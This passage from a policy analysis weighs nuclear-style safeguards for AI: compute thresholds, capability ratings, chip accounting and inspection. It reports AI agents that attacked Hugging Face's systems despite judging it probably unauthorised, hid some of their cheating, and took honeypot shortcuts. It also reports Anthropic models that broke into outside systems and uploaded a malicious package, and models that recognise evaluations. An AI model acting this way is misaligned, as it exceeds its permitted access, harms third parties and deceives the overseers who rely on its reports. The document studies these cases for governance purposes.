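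Much of what OpenAI found supports the critics. When it later ran the hacking test with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The monitoring system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But some evidence also fits the more serious interpretation. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused. Better precautions would probably have prevented this breach, but it would still be worth knowing why the models behaved as they did without them.

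If the fault lay in OpenAI's procedures, an agency should examine logs, staffing and who has the authority to stop a test, much as a nuclear regulator does. If it lay in the model, inspectors would have to test the model itself, but scientists have no agreed way to show that a model is free of such behaviour.

### Had anyone broken a shared rule?

No international body gave the Hugging Face breach an official rating. The closest equivalent is an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), which classes the breach as a malfunction that caused a "disruption of critical infrastructure". The entry carries notices that its text is AI-generated and that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

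The declarations that governments had signed by July 2026 contained no ban on testing a model's hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and no duty to tell other governments when such a test went wrong. Breaking into computers is a crime in most countries, but criminal law usually requires that a person intended it, and OpenAI says that no human directed the agents' actions. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on the developers of powerful models, but it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal use only.

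Investigators have therefore turned to existing laws. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states, including California and Florida. The EU is also investigating. Any of these authorities might find that OpenAI was negligent or misled the public, but the finding would bind OpenAI only under that authority's own law. A laboratory outside the EU and the US could repeat the experiment without breaking any law these authorities enforce, as long as its agents did not access computers belonging to EU or US citizens.

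OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) mentions models from Meta and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

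In these four cases, the people running the tests had themselves made the behaviour possible. Anthropic still judged it misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, whereas OpenAI's agents had tried to hide some of their cheating.

A rule against "misaligned" models would treat these cases differently, and would depend on how inspectors interpreted the models' written reasoning. A rule against unauthorised access to outside systems would cover all of them. Nuclear safeguards are similar, since a finding of diversion does not depend on what the government meant to do with the material. The drawback for AI is that the harm has already begun by the time an agent has entered someone else's network, whereas nuclear inspectors hope to notice missing plutonium before anyone has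 made a bomb.

### When companies stopped training

Both companies later halted some of their work, for different reasons. After the breach, OpenAI suspended some training of its newest models and postponed its largest planned run while it improved security. It later stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026).

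On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No new incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

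OpenAI describes significant costs and delays to its research from these pauses, so they shouldn't be dismissed as gestures. They also show that a developer can stop, which must be possible before an agency could order it. But they don't show a common standard for when to stop. OpenAI halted its most advanced work in September because of one model's limited internet access, while an agent's internet access in May had led to no shutdown. Anthropic's delay had no published trigger that another company could apply to itself.

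OpenAI and Anthropic also decided privately what had to improve before they started again, and when it had improved enough. By contrast, the staff of a nuclear reactor that has exceeded a safety limit need formal approval to restart it, under limits that a national regulator can inspect.

### The case for ordinary rules

Some critics think governments are looking for the wrong kind of agreement. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Lewis Liu, who ran the machine learning company Eigen Technologies, was among those who called the fears about frontier AI deliberately overblown. Three years later, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson argued in more detail against the UN panel's brief.

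In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that by starting with an agent that attacked another company, the panel made a familiar failure of secure design look like a new kind of danger that needs new technical answers. They also object to language in which agents "cheat" or "sacrifice" themselves. In their view, an agent's written reasoning is text that is plausible given its training and instructions, and should not be read as a record of intentions.

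They propose making companies liable for the damage their AI systems do. Governments would then have sufficient grounds to act without settling whether AI might one day destroy humanity, which scientists dispute. Liability would also keep attention on the people who decided how to train and test the systems.

Tucker and colleagues go too far when they write that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do, because OpenAI had also built restrictions, which the agents got around. Their warning about written reasoning is sound, but it matters less for safety than they suggest. OpenAI's monitors detected dangerous activity by scanning that text, and this monitoring is useful whether or not the text reflects anything like an intention.

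Liability also has limits. The UN panel pointed out that courts would have to decide what caused the damage and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one company to cover. The size of the losses is a minor problem for the break-ins of 2026, because a company of OpenAI's size could compensate Hugging Face, but it is a serious one for an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. Countries faced the same problem with nuclear reactors, and many limit what an operator must pay and cover part of the rest from public funds.

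Others would write rules for each use of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that harm usually depends on context. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so testing the model alone won't show whether it is safe. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and banks know the context, have working definitions of harm, and can apply them without a treaty with China.

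Guterres made such a proposal in Geneva. His child safety pledge would commit companies to offer children AI systems only with child-specific testing and independent oversight, and to detect, report and remove sexual images of children. Officials could check compliance with this pledge far more easily than with a promise to keep AI under human control. The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, likewise asked in March 2026 for a definition of AI safety that covers social, political and economic effects.

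Rules of this kind probably suit most of what people do with AI. They fit the 2026 break-ins less well, because these happened during tests at the developers, before the models were used in any sector, so a medicines regulator, for example, would have had no reason to inspect them. Governments can also regulate AI by sector while working with other countries on frontier models. In 2023 Britain published a white paper that left AI regulation to the existing authorities in each field, and hosted the Bletchley summit on frontier models.

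### Does AI have a known route to catastrophe?

Two weeks after OpenAI's leaders proposed an IAEA for AI, the nonproliferation specialist Ian Stewart replied in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) that the nuclear model was a poor fit. He argued that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, whereas the path was plain for nuclear weapons. He also concluded from nuclear history that states need "consensus around the credibility and definition of a global challenge" before they act on it together.

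The path to a nuclear weapon is short, and inspectors can attach quantities and times to it, such as the 8 kg of plutonium and the one-month detection goal. In June 2023, Stewart could find nothing comparable for AI.

In 2023, a warning that AI agents might evade their restrictions, cooperate and attack a company would have been speculation, but this has now happened. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* describes the breach as the first known case in which an AI system chose its own target, outside its developer's intentions. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three came together that summer in a real system.

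The rest of the path to a catastrophe is still conjecture. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, they got in one another's way, and OpenAI shut them down, though slowly. Nobody died. To cause a catastrophe, agents would have to keep running despite people's efforts to stop them, and do far more damage. The panel does not predict that they will, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. Stewart's objection is therefore weaker than before when applied to large cyberattacks, but about as strong as before when applied to human extinction.

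His point about consensus has held up better. The breach led governments to negotiate, and within four months they produced two declarations. But the US and China signed neither, and the experts still disagree about what the breach was an example of.

Nuclear history is a little more encouraging on this point than Stewart's summary suggests. From August 1945, governments all knew what an atomic bomb could do, but they didn't agree on what inspectors should check until 1971. They then let countries continue the activities that Lilienthal's panel had called dangerous and asked them to account for their nuclear material. Governments that can't agree on whether an AI model is misaligned might still agree to report every case in which a model enters a computer system without permission.

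## Could a number mark the limit for AI, as kilograms do for plutonium?

A bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium, and inspectors can weigh plutonium. Neither fact has changed much since 1945, so the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg is about as useful now as it was in the 1970s. Even critics who would cut it to 1 kg differ from the IAEA by only a factor of eight.

Lawmakers and AI companies have looked for a similar threshold for AI. Laws are mostly based on the amount of compute that goes into a model, while company rules are based on what the finished model can do. Researchers also try to estimate how likely a model is to act against its developer's intentions, which is much harder to express as a number.

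### Compute thresholds in EU and Californian law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model (including by simulating attacks on it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

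California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train AI models using more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report on each new model before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Neither law forbids training a larger model or requires a licence for it. A developer that exceeds a threshold only takes on extra duties.

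*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explains why governments settled on compute. Regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover these only after training a model, or even after releasing it. By then someone may have misused the model or stolen it. Developers can estimate compute before training starts. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because few of them can afford such large training runs. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. That is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

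### How much computing is 10^26 FLOP?

Suppose that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The work needed to reach California's threshold is then

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

or 96 days on 30,000 chips. The same chips would reach the EU's threshold in under ten days.

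Engineers can also estimate compute from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, or fragment of a word, in the data. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 FLOP. An inspector could compare the two estimates, but neither is as precise as weighing plutonium. The European Commission's guidelines accept an error of 30 percent, whereas the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 percent when a reprocessing plant balances its plutonium accounts.

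A bigger problem than precision is that a model doesn't change suddenly at 10^26 FLOP, as plutonium does at critical mass. A model trained with slightly less compute would have much the same abilities. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, making algorithms nearly three times as efficient each year. The table uses a factor of three.

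| Years after setting the threshold | Compute for the same capability | Chips needed for a 96-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 30,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,333 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,111 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 370 |

After two years of better algorithms, a developer needs only a ninth of the original compute to get the same result. The threshold would then be wrong by a factor of nine, which is larger than the factor in dispute over the significant quantity.

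The real rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the compute needed for the same performance could fall by a factor of about 3 to 28 over two years. Their data ended in 2023, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, refers to an apparent acceleration in AI progress since then, so a factor of three may now be too low.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

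*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that the threshold will rise over time, so that it keeps covering only a few of the largest models. This makes sense if the aim is to supervise the leading companies. But if the aim is to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Eventually it would cover many more developers, including some that could never compete with OpenAI or Google.

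*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could pause the largest training runs worldwide, but acknowledges that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. It suggests that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly, and notes that the European Commission can already update the EU's figure without a full vote of the European Parliament. The panel would give new models a broad set of tests. If a new model matched an earlier one's results using less compute, the panel could adjust the threshold.

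This is workable, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made compute attractive as a measure. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because the tests can miss unknown dangers, but they still rely on those tests to set the compute threshold. They recommend a substantial safety margin to allow for the tests' imprecision. An international agency would also have to persuade rival governments to accept each revision, which would be difficult because a lower threshold would bring more of their own companies under inspection.

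### Compute after the main training run

Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then improve it with other methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. These later stages can be very large. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI postponed work that included some of its larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of its Astra model, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

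California's law counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU's also counts compute used for work such as generating artificial training data. A model could therefore be below the threshold after pretraining and cross it months later, and an inspector who checked only the pretraining run would miss this.

Neither threshold counts the compute that people use to run a finished model, which can be tiny by comparison. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token. Suppose an agent uses 500 billion parameters for each token and works through 100 million tokens, a budget that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has used in its hacking tests. The total is

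2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 10^20 FLOP

or a millionth of California's threshold. At the speed assumed above, one chip could do this in about three days. Even 1,200 such agents, roughly the number involved in the Hugging Face breach, would use only about a thousandth of the threshold. Training compute can help an agency find the laboratories that make the most capable models, but it can't show who is running a stolen copy.

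### How companies define dangerous capabilities

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written framework that lists dangerous abilities and the precautions a model needs if it has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", with tests designed to give a warning before a model reaches one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic changed both thresholds between its previous report and its *Risk Report* of August 2026.

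Companies can also change what happens when a model crosses a line. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The frameworks define a level by what someone could do with the model, and the developer then chooses tests to estimate that ability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. "Hardened" means strengthened against attack, but the definition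 has no scale for how much and no figure for "many".

### Was Astra's "Critical" rating correct?

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was at that level, making it the first model to receive this rating.

Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included material about those flaws, which made the score less informative. OpenAI therefore made a new version from 20 serious flaws, disclosed only between June and August, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox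 to run commands on the computer, and it went from an ordinary user's access to full control of the operating system.

Outside testers also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39 percent success rate on the security company's Hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, where its success rate was 14 percent. That may be chance, but a challenge's difficulty for a model may not match the label people gave it.

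AISI published its own results on 1 December. It tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones in April, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) covers the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

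GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in compute, while the median cost was $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

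The model succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate on this network is at least 78 percent. Its success rate on other networks could be quite different. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating, and this seems right. The model attacked a strengthened network without help and found routes that nobody had planned, which is close to OpenAI's second condition. But a government that wanted to dispute the rating could argue that the targets were not really hardened, citing the missing defenders, the head start or the unsolved Elite challenges. It could not dispute in this way whether a container holds 8 kg of plutonium.

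The tests also quickly become too easy. Eight months after a model first completed The Last Ones, the two best models solved AISI's hardest range every time, so it could no longer distinguish between them. A treaty that named a particular test would need a new test within a year or so.

Safeguards complicate the measurement further. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency would need to test a model with its safeguards on, to approximate what a customer could do, and with them off, to see what a thief who managed to remove them could do.

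### Can anyone measure misalignment?

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test with "honeypots", targets that let a model cheat by attacking the systems around its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The measured difference probably reflects some improvement, but the test covers only one kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI already knew to look for.

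A good score can also mean that the model recognised the test. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training records does not solve the problem. Cotra adds that developers may have trained their models to do well on the published tests. She finds no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and worries that discussion of auditing has advanced faster than the science.

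Anthropic has published one of the most detailed assessments of this risk. Its August report argues that the risk is low through a series of claims, such as that unnoticed severe, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic relies on experience with earlier models, knowledge of how it trained the new ones, and tests. It also names weaknesses in the argument, including that models may be better at hiding misbehaviour or recognising tests than it believes. A security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its overall estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". No threshold or measurement separates the two terms, whereas nuclear plants use a standard deviation to separate an ordinary accounting difference from an alarm.

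In October, METR, the research institute that also investigated the Hugging Face breach, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. A government can learn very little from a "low" rating if the methods would produce the same rating when the risk was higher.

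METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could not check most of the underlying evidence themselves. Some examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

When METR studied a different risk, AI speeding up AI research, it had better access and saw extensive private data, but was still uncertain. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible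 interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

### What could trigger an inspection, and what would prove a breach?

Compute is the best trigger for an inspection because a developer can declare a large run before it starts, an agency can estimate how long a data centre would need to complete it, and nobody has to decide first whether the model is dangerous. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed, as a commonly proposed threshold for scrutinising a data centre. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would be well below this but would still reach 10^26 FLOP in 96 days, so a threshold for data centres would need to account for how long a run can last.

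Compute could also support a finding of breach if the rule required companies to disclose training runs above a threshold. A company that secretly trained a model above the threshold would have broken the rule whatever the model could do, just as a state can violate its safeguards agreement by hiding a few grams of uranium. With an error of 30 percent, an inspector would need an estimate of at least 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP to be confident that a run had exceeded 10^26. This would prove that the company had failed to declare a run, but not that the model was unsafe.

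A capability test is a better trigger for stricter precautions than for punishment. Under OpenAI's own rules, Astra's Critical rating required stronger safeguards but was not a breach. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it worked on those safeguards. If a dangerous test result were a breach, developers would have a reason to test badly or to avoid testing. An agency could more reasonably find a breach if a developer refused an agreed test, hid the result, or released a model without the safeguards the result required. The agency would still have to judge whether those safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI decided for itself in Astra's case.

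A bad result could justify investigating a model further for misalignment, but no result could rule misalignment out. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a finding by the IAEA Board that inspectors are "not able to verify" that a state has diverted no nuclear material. METR's October review came close to such a finding about Anthropic, but the review had no legal consequences, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it did not.

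## Which nuclear inspection methods would work on AI?

Any agency that enforced rules on AI would need to detect undeclared training runs and false reports, and the IAEA has spent decades developing tools for similar problems. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) lists 24 tools that IAEA staff use to evaluate states and looks for an AI version of each. It takes no position on whether AI should have its own agency.

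The IAEA divides its information into three streams: what states report, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the streams, so a state that files a false report must also make it fit the inspectors' measurements and the public record. Krawec looked for counterparts to the tools in each stream, both for AI model development and for compute. She rated each tool's feasibility by its technical difficulty, the international cooperation it needs, how willing governments and companies are to use it, and how long it would take to set up.

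### A database, voluntary reports and an inventory

Krawec describes three tools in detail, and rates a public database modelled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System as the most feasible. The IAEA's software searches the web for news, company announcements, scientific articles, photographs and social media posts about nuclear activity, and adds new items twice a day. It tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then discard irrelevant items and correct the tags, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI version could collect model releases, patents, research papers and chip shipping records. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

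Part of such a database already exists. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue the largest AI data centres. It has located sites that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). But a public database contains only what somebody has published or photographed, and the IAEA uses its own version to supplement inspections.

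Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states report more to the IAEA than their agreements require, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI companies have published "system cards" on their models' abilities and risks since 2019, and Krawec suggests adding known cases of misuse and detailed results from simulated attacks. Companies might agree to this to prevent stricter laws, but each company would still decide what to leave out.

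Krawec gives a low rating to a hardware inventory, the AI equivalent of the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant submits to the IAEA. Data centre operators would confidentially report their chips, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec considers the idea sound but thinks it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists.

A national government can supply some of that power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, already requires data centres in one of its approval schemes to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Krawec's ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool rather than how much it would prove. An inspector who suspected a company of lying would learn more from a hardware inventory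 they could check on site than from a database of press releases.

### Accounting for chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into two main tasks: checking that companies' declared computing is what they say it is and follows the rules, and checking that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. Each of the main AI counterparts to nuclear accountancy covers only part of this work.

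| Method | What it could show | What it could not show | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Who owns a chip and roughly where it is | What the chip is computing | No global registry; location software is in development |
| Data-centre declarations | The chips, power supply and planned work that the operator reports | Whether the report is complete | Yes, for some sites under US export rules |
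| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present and working | Chips at other sites; past computing | Yes, for export controls |
| Satellite and energy monitoring | Large data centres, including undeclared ones | Small or well-hidden sites; the purpose of the computing | Yes, for large sites |
| Records of training runs | Whether a declared run happened as described | Runs that the operator kept out of the records | Only as research |

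A registry could start at the factory, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Tracking chips already sold is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips sold to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those million chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and all worked together, they could do 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in about three days. This is a worst case, because the chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a registry with a gap that size could not rule out a large secret training run.

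*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using customs records to look for countries that import far more chips than their declared data centres need. Software could also estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because networks also cause delays. Nvidia is developing software of this kind, and in March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. The method can't track chips during shipping, because it works only when they are installed and online.

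Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler check that needs no special software. BIS would pick a chip's serial number at random and ask the owner to send the chip to a nearby US embassy within a day or two. An owner who had secretly moved the chip to another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

### Inspecting a declared data centre

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 30,000 H100 chips and a 30-megawatt power supply. It tells the agency that for the next 96 days the chips will only answer customers' requests and will not train any models.

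Before the visit, the company sends a list of serial numbers, a floor plan, shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors, following the steps Avellar and Grunewald set out for export inspections. On site, the inspectors check a random sample of chips against the list. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, if 300 of the 30,000 chips were missing, the inspectors would need to check 298 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 3,000 were missing, they would need to check only 30.

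Inspectors also have to check that the chips are real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, in place of servers that had already left for China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors check visitors' and hosts' credentials, look for altered labels and test whether the equipment runs. Inspectors can also identify a working chip by a secret digital key stored inside it, which is harder to copy than a label.

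Counting the declared chips doesn't rule out others hidden elsewhere on the site. Inspectors could look for these by comparing the site's expected electricity use with its actual use, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls power accounting. If the site draws 33 megawatts instead of the expected 30, the cause might be about 3,000 undeclared chips or inefficient cooling. With an error of 5 percent, inspectors could miss 1,500 chips. Those chips would need about 193 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so repeated visits during that time would help.

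### Does the computing match the declaration?

The inspectors next have to check whether the chips are really answering customers. To test one way of doing this, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the cable that powers a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the current's usual patterns when the chip is idle or answering requests, then raised an alarm whenever the current departed from them.

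The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches in which the chip was training a model, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training that he hid among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results are impressive for one chip, but 30,000 chips with the same false-alarm rate would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour. That figure is uncertain because the rate is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them at once, as would happen in a large training run. Kimpson's test model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters, and the method still needs a trial on a full cluster, a large group of connected chips.

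The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the company secretly trained a model while the inspectors made that recording, the program could treat training as normal and fail to raise an alarm later. Inspectors can test the alarm by running known training themselves, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every bad recording.

Now suppose the company had declared a training run instead. It would save copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the data and code it used between them. It would give the inspectors a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors would later choose a stretch of training at random, have a computer repeat it and compare the result with the saved weights. The hashes would stop the company from rewriting its records after learning which stretch the inspectors had chosen.

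The company would not want to hand over its model for this check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate data centre that both sides have examined and trust. The centre would repeat the computation and give the inspectors only the answer they need, not the weights or data.

Inspectors could then draw up a balance, much as the IAEA does for plutonium. At the speed assumed for the H100, the site can do 10^26 FLOP in 96 days. If the company's records and the chips' idle time account for 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the remaining 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to nuclear "material unaccounted for". It could come from failed runs or from chips working more slowly than expected, but it would also be enough to train a secret model at the EU's threshold.

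A further check would cover the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every connection to the outside world and record hashes of the traffic. The company would keep the data, and inspectors could later ask to have samples checked. If one record in a thousand was false, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record. The device would not stop secret training, but it would make the resulting model hard to send out over the network. Cankaya and colleagues have not built it yet, but they think a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version in a few months.

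An agency that opened today could therefore count the chips in this data centre and estimate their power use, but it could not reliably confirm what they had computed. Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that physical inspections and basic power monitoring are ready for use, while proof of training and meters built into chips still need research. He cites an estimate that built-in security mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

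Harack and colleagues were more optimistic in July 2025, judging that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. That seems plausible, because most of the parts exist in some form. However, the work still seemed to be at an early stage by late 2026, with one test run on a single chip and one device that existed only as a design.

### Software is intangible, but chips are not

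In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (June 2023), Afina and Lewis argued that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI because it is mostly software, which people can copy and use almost anywhere. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need special materials that inspectors can detect from tiny traces. Afina and Lewis preferred an agency modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and national approval of AI products similar to US drug regulation.

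Harack and colleagues reply that AI still has to run on hardware. Data and algorithms are hard to control, but chips are physical objects, and specialised chips far outperform the rest. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their plan to work that uses thousands of chips for months. Inspectors can see the buildings where a company trains a frontier model, even though they can't see the model itself.

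Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same type of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on one analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one.

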